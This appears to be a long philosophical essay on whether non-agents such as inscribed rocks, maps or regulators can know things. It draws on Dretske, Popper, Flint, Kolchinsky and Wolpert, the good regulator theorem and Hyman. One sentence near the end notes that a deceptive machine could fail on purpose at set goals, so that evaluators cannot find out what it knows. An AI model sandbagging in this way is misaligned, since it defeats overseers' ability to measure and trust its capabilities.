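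Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. Chalmers can accept this, since he also thought Putnam had matched a single run. They disagree about whether a single run is enough. It isn't enough for a navigator, who needs a chart that would have been different if the surveyors had found a different coast. We cannot give a rock that property by inventing a code for it afterwards.

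So pairing a rock's states with something is not enough to make the rock represent it. But Chalmers's account is about which programs a system runs. Two computers could run the same drawing program on the same file, one to display a coastline and the other to display the edge of a stain with the same shape. Something other than the program must therefore determine what the file represents.

### The job of indicating

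Dretske argued in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It* that what a thing represents depends on its function. The alcohol in a thermometer represents the temperature because we have given it the function of indicating the temperature. If we pour the same alcohol into a bottle and keep it as medicine, it still expands when the room gets warmer, but it no longer represents the temperature, truly or falsely. Dretske thought the same is true of ink in books and events in our brains, except that brain events get their functions naturally rather than by convention.

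This explains how a representation can be wrong. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that there is water in that place. It still means water when a mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. For Dretske, a false belief is the same kind of mistake, as when a child who has learned what birds are sees an aeroplane and says "bird".

On this view, the fisherman's carving represents the island if he made it to show what the island looks like. If he had left out a peak, the carving would have misrepresented the island. The cracked rock carries no information about the island and has no function, so it represents nothing. The bleached rock does carry information, but like the bottled alcohol, it does not have the function of informing anyone, so it doesn't represent the island, even though it may well be more accurate than the carving.

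A representation can be true by luck. If the fisherman had never seen the island and carved a skyline from imagination, he might have got it right by chance. duck_master's definition doesn't exclude such cases, but it could easily be revised to do so. Silva (2020), in *Possessing Reasons*, observes that nearly all theories make knowledge a kind of non-accidental true belief, which makes it a kind of non-accidental true representation.

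Silva discusses Agnes, who is connected to a machine that gives her false experiences. It seems to her that her brother is crossing a stage to collect his diploma, and at that moment he is. Her belief is true, but the machine has cut her off from the event. The fisherman who guessed the skyline was similarly cut off from the island, but the one who copied it was not.

We could therefore amend the definition to require a simple, true and non-accidental representation. The copied skyline meets this requirement, but Silva holds that knowledge is only one kind of non-accidental true representation, so the rock may still not know what the island looks like. For example, someone who knows the premises of an argument may see that a conclusion follows from them a moment before believing it. Silva thinks this person is already aware of the conclusion but does not yet know it, because knowing requires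 belief.

### Use by a reader

Another answer, associated with Ruth Millikan, begins with whoever uses the representation. *Demands on a representational theory* (Ramsey, 2007) describes one reading of her theory, in which a state functions as a representation when an interpreter "consumes" it, treating it as a sign that something is the case. Charles Peirce had similarly held that representation always involves an interpreter as well as a sign and its object.

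The interpreter need not be a person. When a honeybee dances, other bees fly off in the direction the dance indicates. Many flowers have markings, often visible only in ultraviolet light, that guide insects to a landing place. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) counts these markings as representations in the everyday sense, though they represent what to do rather than how things are.

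Ramsey considered driftwood that washes up on an empty beach and happens to spell "UNINHABITED BEACH", or to lie in the shape of a route to a nearby lake. He thought that it represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. By this standard, a sailor who used the cracked rock or the bleached rock to recognise the island would turn it into a representation. The carved rock would also represent nothing if nobody, not even the fisherman, ever used it, which seems overly strict. Ramsey notes that Millikan's theory is complex and allows other readings, and a less strict version might say that a carving represents something if it is of a kind that people make for readers.

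These accounts have more trouble with brains than with rocks. If a representation needs an interpreter with a mind, then representations in the brain need an interpreter inside the head, whose own representations need another interpreter, and so on. The interpreter must therefore be something simpler than a mind. Ramsey complained that Millikan never clearly explains what it means for part of a brain to consume a representation, and that she seems to count even the flow of adrenaline in a frightened animal as something close to a representation.

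With the rocks, at least, the interpreter is clearly the sailor, not the rock. The sailor may learn what the island looks like by interpreting the line.

### What the carving does for the rock

Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge to anyone who says that a system contains representations. They must explain what a state does as a representation, beyond acting as a cause. He drew an analogy with a biologist who says that some structure in the body is a pump. If we ask how it works as a pump and learn only that it absorbs a chemical, we should conclude that it is a sponge.

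Explaining what a state is about does not explain what makes it function as a representation. A compass needle indicates north because its position depends on the Earth's magnetic field. It functions as a representation because travellers use it to find their way, and someone could understand perfectly how the needle depends on the field without knowing about this use.

Ramsey argued that many states that scientists call representations are only causes. He objected to counting a brain state as a representation just because something in the environment reliably triggers it. As Ward explains, the immune system reliably reacts to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. If reliable reactions were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would be true but uninteresting. Ramsey therefore thought that Dretske's account, despite its virtues, describes something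 that isn't recognisably representation.

Not everyone accepts this. Robert Rupert has argued that a scientific concept of representation doesn't have to match the everyday one, and that detectors can be genuine representations when they belong to a cognitive system. *Representation Re-construed* defends treating detectors as representations by adding the condition that we ascribe natural representations only to systems we think of as organisms. This excludes rocks, but leaves open why we think of some systems as organisms and not others, and whether a robot could be one.

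Ramsey thought that systems that solve problems by using an internal model do meet his challenge. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Representation Reconsidered*, the central idea is that treating such a system's internal states as representations explains how it solves its problems. Suppose a ship's autopilot plots a course on a stored chart and avoids a reef. We can explain its success by saying that the chart shows the reef in the right place. If the chart had been wrong, the autopilot would have followed it anyway and hit the reef.

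The carved rock does nothing that we could explain in this way. Rain runs down the grooves, but nothing the rock does goes better if they match the island, or worse if they don't. Carving an instruction into the rock instead wouldn't change this. Ward proposes that a state that directs a system represents an instruction only if it can help bring about an outcome through different kinds of behaviour. "Turn back" might get a walker home by any of several paths, but it doesn't direct the rock, because the rock has no behaviour.

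The rock also doesn't throw information away in the way Dretske thought recognition requires. The program that reads the letter A does this, but the video recorder does not. Losing detail, as when a cheap camera blurs the petals of a daisy or dust wears away marks on a rock, isn't the same as recognising something. Blurred photographs of two daisies still differ from each other, and the camera hasn't sorted either one with other daisies.

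A carved sentence is a better candidate for knowledge. Dretske contrasted a picture of an apple, which also shows its colour and surroundings, with the statement that it is an apple, which leaves them out. The words "A daisy grew here" carved on a rock likewise convey only that a daisy grew there. But the person who carved them recognised the daisy, and the rock itself would not have detected the difference if a rose had grown there instead.

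### Books that nobody reads

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) argued that knowledge can exist without a knower. He distinguished subjective knowledge, which consists of states of mind and dispositions to act, from objective knowledge, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. He thought that philosophers from Locke to Russell had studied subjective knowledge, which he considered irrelevant to understanding scientific knowledge.

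To show that objective knowledge is real, Popper imagined a disaster that destroys all our machines and tools and everything we have learned about using them. If the libraries survive and we can still learn from them, civilisation can recover after much suffering. If the libraries burn too, it will not recover for many millennia. In both cases nobody knows how to build a machine, so the difference must lie in the books.

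This is a good argument that books matter, but it doesn't show that they know anything. If the machines had survived instead, civilisation would also have recovered faster, but we would not conclude that a lathe knows how to make a screw.

Popper held that a book can contain objective knowledge even if nobody wrote it and nobody ever reads it. Suppose that a computer prints tables of logarithms to 50 decimal places, and libraries find them too cumbersome to use. People may never look at many of the figures, but in Popper's view each one contains objective knowledge. It is enough that someone could decipher the tables, such as visitors from space who found them after humans had died out.

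Popper compared books to nests. A wasps' nest is still a nest after the wasps have left. Popper had a nesting box in his garden that birds seemed not to notice for some years, until some blue tits started to build in it but soon gave up. He thought that the box was objectively suitable or unsuitable for nesting whether or not any bird ever used it, and that a book can likewise be objectively intelligible before anyone has read it.

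The usual objection is that books contain knowledge but do not know anything. Anthony Kenny drew the same distinction between containing information and knowing. Popper would not have disagreed, because he accepted that scientific knowledge is not knowledge in the ordinary sense of "I know". What he called objective knowledge can even be false, so an out-of-date timetable contains objective knowledge. It also includes theories that nobody has thought of, so a theorem belongs to it whether or not anyone carves the proof on a rock. Popper's view supports the claim that an inscribed rock contains knowledge, but not duck_master's claim that the rock knows.

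### Does the inscribed rock know?

It is easy to contain a true representation, which is a problem for the possible reply that, for a rock, knowing just means containing knowledge. Suppose a well is poisoned, and someone has carved "It is false that this well is poisoned" on a stone beside it. The inscription includes the words "this well is poisoned", which are a simple and true representation of a fact. By duck_master's definition, the stone seems to know that the well is poisoned, even though anyone who trusted the whole inscription would believe that it isn't.

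duck_master could reply that only complete statements count. Then suppose that one side of the stone says "This well is poisoned" and the other says "This well is safe". The stone contains a simple representation of the truth, whichever it is. If the carver of the true side had tested the water, the representation isn't accidental either. But we wouldn't say that a person who had merely read both sides knew whether the well was safe. That person would first have to accept one statement and reject the other, and the stone can't do that.

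A stone with only the true statement carved on it still cannot accept anything. Removing the false statement spares the reader a choice, but it doesn't give the stone an opinion. So the stone does not know what is carved on it, even when the carving is true, simple and carefully engraved.

A rock carved with a valid proof does not know the theorem, any more than a rock carved with a subtly invalid one does, because a reader still has to check the proof. A proof is nonetheless the most tempting case, because the reader can check it from the marks alone. If frost had cracked a rock into the shape of a map, we would have no reason to trust the map until we had compared it with the coast. If frost had spelled out a valid proof, a mathematician could go through the steps and come to know the theorem. This may be why duck_master thought that a proof would be enough for the rock to know the answer.

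### Notches for the moon

duck_master also hoped that simplicity would explain when knowledge is actionable, and suggested that it is actionable if and only if it is succinct in terms of natural abstractions, meaning roughly the concepts that the world itself makes convenient for describing it.

Flint's counterexample was the piece of wood with notches that track the moon. The notches are simpler than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics, but the textbook is far more useful, even as a PDF stored as a long string of zeros and ones that nobody can read without software.

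If the notches cover enough months, you could find a pattern in them and predict roughly where the moon will be next week. But with the textbook and a few measurements, you could work out the moon's path, where a cannonball will land, and how fast a satellite must travel to stay in orbit.

Appealing to natural abstractions doesn't obviously help. "Force" and "mass" are excellent concepts for summarising how things move, but "moon" and "night" are natural concepts too, and the notches are a very compact record in those terms. However, the notches record only where one object has been, while a reader can use the textbook to predict what will happen to objects its author never saw.

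## Knowledge as readiness for action

A mechanics textbook is more valuable than a notched stick because a reader can do more with it. Flint had reserved "knowledge" for information that is ready to be acted on, so it was natural to look for knowledge in the actions themselves. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) examines the proposal that knowledge is whatever brings about effective, goal-directed action. The difficulty is in explaining what this means for a physical system without first assuming that the system is an agent.

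### A computer with one shot

Flint's first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite. It scans the sky for radio signals and combines many noisy observations into an estimate of the satellite's position. It has only enough power to transmit once.

At the start, the computer has a fairly good chance of eventually finding the satellite, wherever it is. Just before it transmits, it has settled on one position, so it will almost certainly succeed if the satellite is there and fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Its success has therefore come to depend more on how the world is.

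This is odd, because we usually think that knowledge makes people more flexible. Flint imagined someone who grows up in a community without technology, moves to a modern city and learns to use a search engine. The newcomer can find food, housing and a doctor much more easily. But they would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers, and a search engine can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. The knowledge helps them because search engines in the actual world are mostly accurate.

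Flint turned this into a test, which we can call the displacement test:

1. Put a system into an environment and leave it there for a while.
2. Move it without warning into a different but similar environment, and measure how well it performs.
3. Compare this with how well it would have performed if it had been in the second environment from the start.
4. Repeat this for many other environments.

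The more the system loses by being moved, the more knowledge it had accumulated about the place it came from.

Flint applied the test to go-karts. A planning kart uses a camera to see the shape of the next turn and prepares for it. A bumping kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects a little and carries on. A recording kart drives like the bumping kart but saves all its sensor data. Suppose each kart is entering a right turn when we freeze the world and replace it with a left turn. The times in this table are invented.

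| Kart | Left turn approached normally | Left turn swapped in | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10 seconds | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Bumping | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Recording | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 0 seconds |

The planning kart has already begun to steer right and needs time to recover, so it counts as knowing about the turn under this test. The other two karts do what they would have done anyway, so they do not. This is an improvement on mutual information, under which the recording kart knew the most.

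But the size of the loss is a poor measure of how much a kart knows. If we gave the planning kart a faster processor, it might notice the swap at once and finish in 11 seconds. Its loss would fall from 4 seconds to 1, but it would know no less about the right turn.

The displacement test also detects commitment to an estimate whether or not the estimate is true. Suppose the satellite computer has locked on to the wrong part of the sky. If we move it to a world where the satellite is in some third place, it will do worse than if it had started there, so it passes the test even though it never knew where the satellite was. Flint recognised that the position a system is committed to has to match the actual one, but the test doesn't check this. We would also have to ask how well the system was doing before we moved it.

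### The ship that sinks

Flint gave up the proposal because of a case in which a ship maps a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depends on the map, so the ship's performance doesn't show that knowledge was accumulating on board. But a visitor could have watched the crew draw an accurate map, and Flint thought it strange to deny that the map was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

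Flint stipulated that the ship was sailing into a storm that was certain to destroy it, in order to block the reply that the ship could have survived and the crew would then have used the map.

One commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* suggested that "containing knowledge" can refer either to how much knowledge is in an object, whether or not anyone can get at it, or to how easily a particular agent can get it out. The sunken map contains knowledge only in the first sense, but the recording kart contains knowledge in that sense too. We could stop the kart, take out its hard drive and find accurate sensor readings, and it would be just as strange to deny that these are knowledge merely because the kart never used them. For the commenter, the map and the kart differ only in how hard they are to use.

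This seems right, and it undermines Flint's use of the two cases. Flint relied on actual use to deny knowledge to the recording kart, but on possible use to grant it to the ship. We should apply the same standard to both.

Another commenter proposed to define knowledge relative to a reader. A parchment contains knowledge about a coastline, for a given helmsman, to the extent that the helmsman can adjust the steering to the coastline by looking at the parchment and not at the coast. The commenter spelled out when a helmsman is actually using such knowledge:

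- Changing the marks on the parchment would change how the helmsman steers.
- With the parchment, the ship would reach the harbour from a wider range of starting conditions than without it.
- Seeing the coast as well would add little for a helmsman who has the parchment.
- Seeing the coast would add a lot for a helmsman who doesn't.

On this definition, 10,000 hours of video from passing ships would contain less knowledge for the helmsman than a map, because the steering could not depend on the shape of the coast until the helmsman had worked it out from the video.

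To cover the sunken map, we have to consider what a helmsman could do rather than what a helmsman actually does. The commenter suggested asking whether a small change, such as putting the map on someone's ship, would get them to use it. But a helmsman on the other side of the world would have no use for the map unless we also changed where they want to go, which isn't a small change. The commenter noticed this problem but didn't solve it.

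Charlie Steiner, another reader, tried to explain the intuition instead of defending it. He suggested that we classify a map as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it because we expect people to be able to read maps. If he is right, what makes the map knowledge depends on who might be around to read it as well as on the parchment and ink. This agrees with what Craig said about informants, and it explains why the sunken map seems to be knowledge while the scratches on the orbiting rock do not, although nobody will read either.

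### Having to act alike

In a comment on Flint's post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a different way to connect knowledge and action. He suggested imagining that people choose an action for every possible state of the world, subject to constraints, rather than first receiving information and then choosing what to do, as we usually imagine. Missing information is a constraint, just as a budget is, because people who cannot tell two states apart have to act the same way in both.

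Wentworth's example was a medieval smith who wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the iron is of one kind and half of another, and that a plough sells for 10 coins with the right treatment and 4 with the wrong one. A smith who can't tell the two kinds apart has to treat them alike, and earns 7 coins per plough on average. If a merchant supplies each batch with a slip of paper whose symbols depend on the composition, the smith can earn 10. The slip is therefore worth up to 3 coins per plough, even though it only removes the constraint of treating both kinds alike and leaves the smith's skill and equipment unchanged.

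Wentworth's constraint follows from the definition that Fagin and colleagues gave. If a component's actions depend only on its local state, it can't act differently in two global states where its local state is the same.

The model also applies to the ship. Once the smith can read the slip, the constraint is gone, even if the smith dies before lighting the forge. Likewise, a crew with a map can steer differently along different coastlines, whether or not it lives to do so. The range of plans open to the crew on Monday is what matters, and a storm later that week doesn't change it.

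An ordinary rock has no such range. It does the same thing whatever is happening on Earth because it has no other action to take, not because it can't tell one situation from another. Carving the day's news into it every morning wouldn't change that. The slip of paper has no actions to choose from either, so on Wentworth's model the smith, not the paper, gains from what is written on it. But the model assumes that we know someone's possible actions and goals. Wentworth presented it as a model of economic agents, for whom this is a reasonable assumption.

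### The pebble in its hollow

Flint's test relies on the same assumption, but less explicitly. A pebble on a stream bed might wear down over many years until it fits snugly into its hollow. If we move it to a hollow of a different shape, it fits badly and the current soon carries it off. If it had lain in the second hollow from the start, it would have worn down to fit that one and stayed there. The pebble does worse because it was moved, so by the displacement test it has accumulated knowledge of its hollow.

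The test can apply to a pebble even though the pebble isn't trying to stay where it is, because the test requires only that somebody has decided what counts as doing well. Moving the pebble lowers its score if we measure how long it stays put, but raises its score if we measure how soon it reaches the sea. The physical facts are the same in both cases, yet the pebble has knowledge of its hollow under only one of these measures.

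The same applies in principle to the karts. We assumed that a good kart finishes the turn quickly. If we had scored the karts by how hard they hit the wall, moving the planning kart might have improved its score.

Flint had granted, in a reply to Chris_Leong, that knowledge exists with respect to a goal. This concedes more than it seems to, because the project aimed to define knowledge without using "agent" as a basic term, and having a goal is much of what distinguishes an agent from a non-agent. If we already know which systems have goals, we can ignore the pebble and test only those. But then we have assumed that a knower must be an agent, and the test gives us no evidence for that assumption.

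### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) tried to avoid this problem by choosing continued existence as a goal that makes sense for any physical object. They defined semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to keep existing. They meant the definition to apply to rocks and hurricanes as well as to living things.

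They calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a system, an environment and a period of time, and specify how likely each combination of their states is at the start.
2. Choose a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at the end. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the system's entropy. A living bacterium, for example, can take only a tiny fraction of the forms that its atoms could take, so if the entropy is high, the bacterium is probably dead.
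3. Scramble the correlations between the system and its environment at the start, while leaving everything else as it was. The amount by which viability falls is the value of the information.
4. Try scrambling only some of the correlations. Find the smallest number of bits that one can leave in place without changing the system's viability. That number is the amount of semantic information.

For example, suppose food is in one of two places and an animal knows which. The animal also has 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. It has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment, but only 1 bit of semantic information.

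Kolchinsky and Wolpert also worked through a small simulation. Food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle, at place 3, and has exact information about where the food is. It moves towards the food one step at a time and eats when it is no more than one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

The agent starts with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it immediately, so it never needs to distinguish between these three. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives

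2 × (1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

of semantic information. The other 0.95 bits are accurate but useless to it. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits, because the agent then often walks the wrong way and starves.

Suppose the traces on the orbiting rock's surface carry a million bits of mutual information with human affairs. To scramble this information, we pair each possible rock with a randomly chosen history of the Earth. The rocks last just as long as before, so their entropy at the end is the same and the value of the information is zero. Since we can scramble everything without any loss, the smallest number of bits we need to leave in place is also zero, which means the rock has no semantic information.

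Kolchinsky and Wolpert reach much the same conclusion about rocks in fields. Swapping the rocks between fields would barely change how many crumble to dust within a year. Moving hurricanes to other warm seas for an hour would also have little effect on them. But birds that had hidden food in one forest would probably starve if we moved them to another.

This result is attractive, but whether it holds depends on the rock. Suppose the current grinds a pebble to sand unless the pebble fits its hollow. Swapping pebbles between hollows would then destroy them sooner, so each pebble's shape carries semantic information about its hollow. Or suppose coastal villagers look after rocks carved with maps that prove accurate and break up the others for building stone. If the match between the maps and the coast were scrambled, the villagers would break many more rocks. By this measure, an accurate map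 carries semantic information for the rock it is carved on, though only because of what the villagers know and do.

Most knowledge also has too little to do with survival. Someone who learns that a distant galaxy has a companion is no more likely to live to the end of the year, so the measure treats this information the same way as the scratches on the orbiting rock. Worse, Kolchinsky and Wolpert say a system misrepresents the world when its information makes it less able to maintain itself. A mother who runs into a burning house because she knows her child is inside doesn't misrepresent anything, even though she is less likely to survive than one who has no idea.

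Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist, not the system, chooses the viability function. They defend their choice by arguing that any physical object can persist or fail to, and that an agent usually has to exist to achieve anything else it wants. They also suggest reversing the usual order of explanation, so that a system counts as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. If this worked, we wouldn't have to know which things are agents before asking which of them have knowledge. But the pebble and the villagers' maps would then be agents to some small degree, which is a reason to doubt that it works.

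### Must a good regulator be a model?

So far we have tried to define knowledge in terms of action. One could also argue in the other direction, that anything that acts well enough must know something about its surroundings. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), made a famous claim of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They concluded that a brain must model its environment to keep its owner alive successfully and efficiently.

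Conant and Ashby's theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system to be controlled, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R determine together. With a thermostat, S might be the weather, R the heating and Z the temperature of the room. They call regulation successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by the entropy of Z. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, so R is a function of S.

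The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another. If it always brought about whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would fall. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never does this.
2. The regulator might still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. This does no harm, but it is unnecessarily complex, so the simplest regulator always takes the same one.

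*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the first step with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose its action in one of them gets the usual outcome five times in six and another outcome one time in six, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If it always takes the better action instead, the entropy is zero.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the regulator has a model in any ordinary sense. A function of S may have the same value for every S. If doing nothing produces the steadiest outcome, then a regulator that always does nothing, such as a rock, satisfies the theorem and counts as a model of its system.

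A steady outcome need not be a good one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. One reader of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by Wentworth, imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tried to clear the rubbish would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so the state of the streets would vary. One that did nothing would let the streets fill up, which gives a lower entropy, so it would be the better regulator by Conant and Ashby's criterion. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see the exact state of the system, which removes most of the need for a model.

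Wentworth wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) similarly argues that the theorem relies on a definition of "internal model" so broad that it covers systems that don't use an internal model. If so, the theorem is not evidence that agents need internal models to act optimally.

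Wentworth tried to repair the theorem by dividing the regulator's information in two. The regulator first receives some data, from which it may store a summary. It receives its task later, when the data are no longer available. If there is only one possible task, it can store the right action. But suppose there are so many possible tasks that any difference in what the data reveal about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. An optimal regulator then has to store everything the data reveal about the system. If it also stores no more than it needs, the summary contains exactly that information.

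This is a much better reason to say that the regulator has a model, and it helps answer a question left over from the notched stick. The notches are enough if the only task is to say roughly where the moon will be. Someone who might be asked about the moon, a cannonball or a satellite, and doesn't know which in advance, needs something more like the textbook.

### The model that a doorstop has

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those that can't see everything around them. It concerns which beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator:

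1. The observer decides which combined states of the regulator and its environment are good, such as those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C.
2. The regulator is a good one if there is some set of these states that the pair will never leave once they are in it.
3. For each state of the regulator, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states that go with it in that set.

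Virgo and colleagues showed that, whatever the regulator senses, the new belief attributed to it in this way is one that a person with the old belief could reasonably reach, if we allow the person to forget some details.

Virgo and colleagues then applied the theorem to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the door and everything around it are in one of the good states that will last. This belief never changes, because nothing that happens to the door changes the doorstop. So according to the theorem, a rock that holds a door open has a model of the door, but a trivial one. They contrasted the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

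The paper acknowledges that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer at least as much as to the regulator, and that another observer might attribute different ones. This makes the theorem consistent with McCarthy's and Dennett's views about when it is useful to describe a machine as having beliefs, but it also means the theorem cannot settle whether the rock knows anything about the door. The rock and the detective differ in how much their states change with what happens around them, and the theorem applies equally to both.

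### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

A stronger result requires an agent that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's choices contain an accurate model of its environment. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state. Their theorem assumes the following:

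- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any one of them to any other.
- The probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions and never chooses at random.
- For every goal that consists of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, it does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect agent.

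Suppose the true probability of some change is P. Someone who knows only what the agent would do, given each goal, can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and about 0.0075 for one that can handle 10,001.

A robot with a sticky button shows how the choices reveal the probabilities. The button works 70 per cent of the time, but we don't know this and aren't allowed to press it. Instead, we give the robot a choice of two goals: in its next ten presses, the button works at most r times, or it works more than r times. The robot's first move must show which goal it has chosen. It can't influence whether the button works, so it should choose the more likely goal. When r is 6, that is "more than six", with a 65 per cent chance. When r is 7, it is "at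 most seven", with a 62 per cent chance. A perfect robot would switch between these two values of r only if the button worked between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time, so we have learned roughly how reliable the button is. With 100 presses, we could find the figure to within about one percentage point.

The requirement of several steps is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

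The competence assumption is demanding, since it rules out any agent that fails completely at even one of the relevant goals. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that all failed completely at some goals, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as they learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate one would expect from the theorem.

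*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that sometimes choose at random. For agents that choose at random, δ has to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals about the button would succeed half the time, whatever the button was like. That is always at least half as good as the best possible result, and it takes no knowledge of the button. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

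Richens and colleagues decline to say whether these agents know how their environment works. They claim only that the agent's policy, the rule that connects goals and situations to actions, encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. There is a case for calling this knowledge. Someone could learn how reliable the button is by questioning the robot, without going near the button, so the robot contributes something that the waterfall in Aaronson's example did not. And because the theorem concerns what the agent would do if it had other goals, it doesn't matter whether the agent ever acts on them. Likewise, the crew of the doomed ship would have steered by the map if somebody had asked them to return to an earlier bay.

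However, the argument depends only on the robot's policy. We could list which goal the robot would choose for each value of r and carve the list on a rock. A reader could then work out the button's reliability from the rock just as well as from the robot. If that were enough for knowledge, the rock would know about the button too. The robot differs from the rock in what it can do, because it would actually make the choices on the list.

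The theorem shows that competent agents have accurate models, but an agent with an accurate model might still plan badly. Richens and colleagues point out that their method could then underestimate what the agent knows. It could also underestimate what the deceptive machine that worried Flint knows, because the machine could fail on purpose at the goals we set it. The theorem would then no longer guarantee that we could find out what it knew.

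## Whether something that cannot act could know

The robot with the sticky button and the rock carved with a list of its choices hold the same information about the button, but only the robot can act on it. If knowing something consists in having an ability of this kind, then a thing that could never act could never know anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. Knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it.
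2. Only something that can do things for reasons can be guided by a fact.
3. Anything that can do things for reasons is an agent.
4. So only agents know anything.

This gives a plausible answer about rocks. It is harder to say what it implies about a person who is awake and thinking but cannot move.

### Steering by a map

In 1929 the Cambridge philosopher F. P. Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. A chart guides a ship only if a helmsman reads it, but if you believe that the harbour lies to the north, you are already prepared to turn north when you want to reach it. On this view, a map carved on a rock is not one of the rock's beliefs, because the rock doesn't steer by it.

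People steer by false maps too, so Ramsey's comparison doesn't distinguish knowledge from mere belief. Anthony Kenny addresses knowledge more directly by contrasting containing information, which is a state, with knowing, which is an ability. A timetable contains the information that a train leaves at 9.15. Someone who knows this can catch the train, tell a friend about it or complain when it is late. The timetable can do none of these things, however much information it contains.

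In 1999, John Hyman gave a more precise account of knowledge as an ability. On his definition, which Campbell quotes in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, a person knows that p if and only if the fact that p can be that person's reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something.

The reason has to be the fact itself, not just a belief that happens to be true. Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, illustrates this with an example from Jennifer Hornsby. Edmund skates at the edge of a pond because a normally reliable friend told him that the ice in the middle was thin. The friend had no idea whether it was and only wanted to keep him out of the middle, but the ice there is in fact thin. Edmund keeps to the edge because he believes that the ice is thin, not because it is thin. He also doesn't know that it is thin, as we would expect from Hyman's definition.

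Longworth reads Gilbert Ryle as having held a similar view in 1949. On this reading, knowledge provides the ability to do whatever one does in the light of the facts. It is not an ability to do any particular thing, so someone who has never skated can know that the ice is thin.

*Is Knowledge the Ability to ϕ for the Reason That P?* (2014) disputes Hyman's definition, arguing that when a fact causes someone to believe it, the person can sometimes act for that reason without knowing the fact. If so, being able to act for a reason is not enough for knowledge. But it could still be necessary, which is all the argument about rocks requires.

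### Does thinking count as doing?

Hyman's definition mentions believing, wanting and doubting as well as doing. His example of Henry, which Campbell retells, shows why it needs to cover more than doing. Henry watches McEnroe win what he thinks is this year's Wimbledon final on television, but the cameras have failed and he is seeing a recording of last year's match. McEnroe is, in fact, also winning this year's final. Henry remembers that his brother bet on McEnroe and infers that his brother has won £100. Hyman says that Henry infers this because he believes that McEnroe is the champion, not because McEnroe is the champion. Henry therefore doesn't know that McEnroe is the champion.

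If the broadcast had been live, the fact that McEnroe won could have been Henry's reason for his conclusion, and he would have known it without moving. This raises a difficulty for the argument that only agents know. If "doing things" means moving one's body, then a fact can guide something that does nothing, because it can guide an inference. If "doing things" includes drawing conclusions, it is no longer obvious that everything that does things for reasons is an agent.

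Galen Strawson has argued that most of our thinking is not action. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), he counts only volition and "catalysis", or preparing one's mind to receive thoughts, as mental actions. If you try to multiply 17 by 19 in your head, you can set yourself the problem and ignore distractions, but you don't choose to conclude that the answer is 323. Other philosophers count judgements as actions. If Strawson is right, Henry's inference was not an action, even though he made it for a reason. Then something that could think but never act could meet Hyman's definition.

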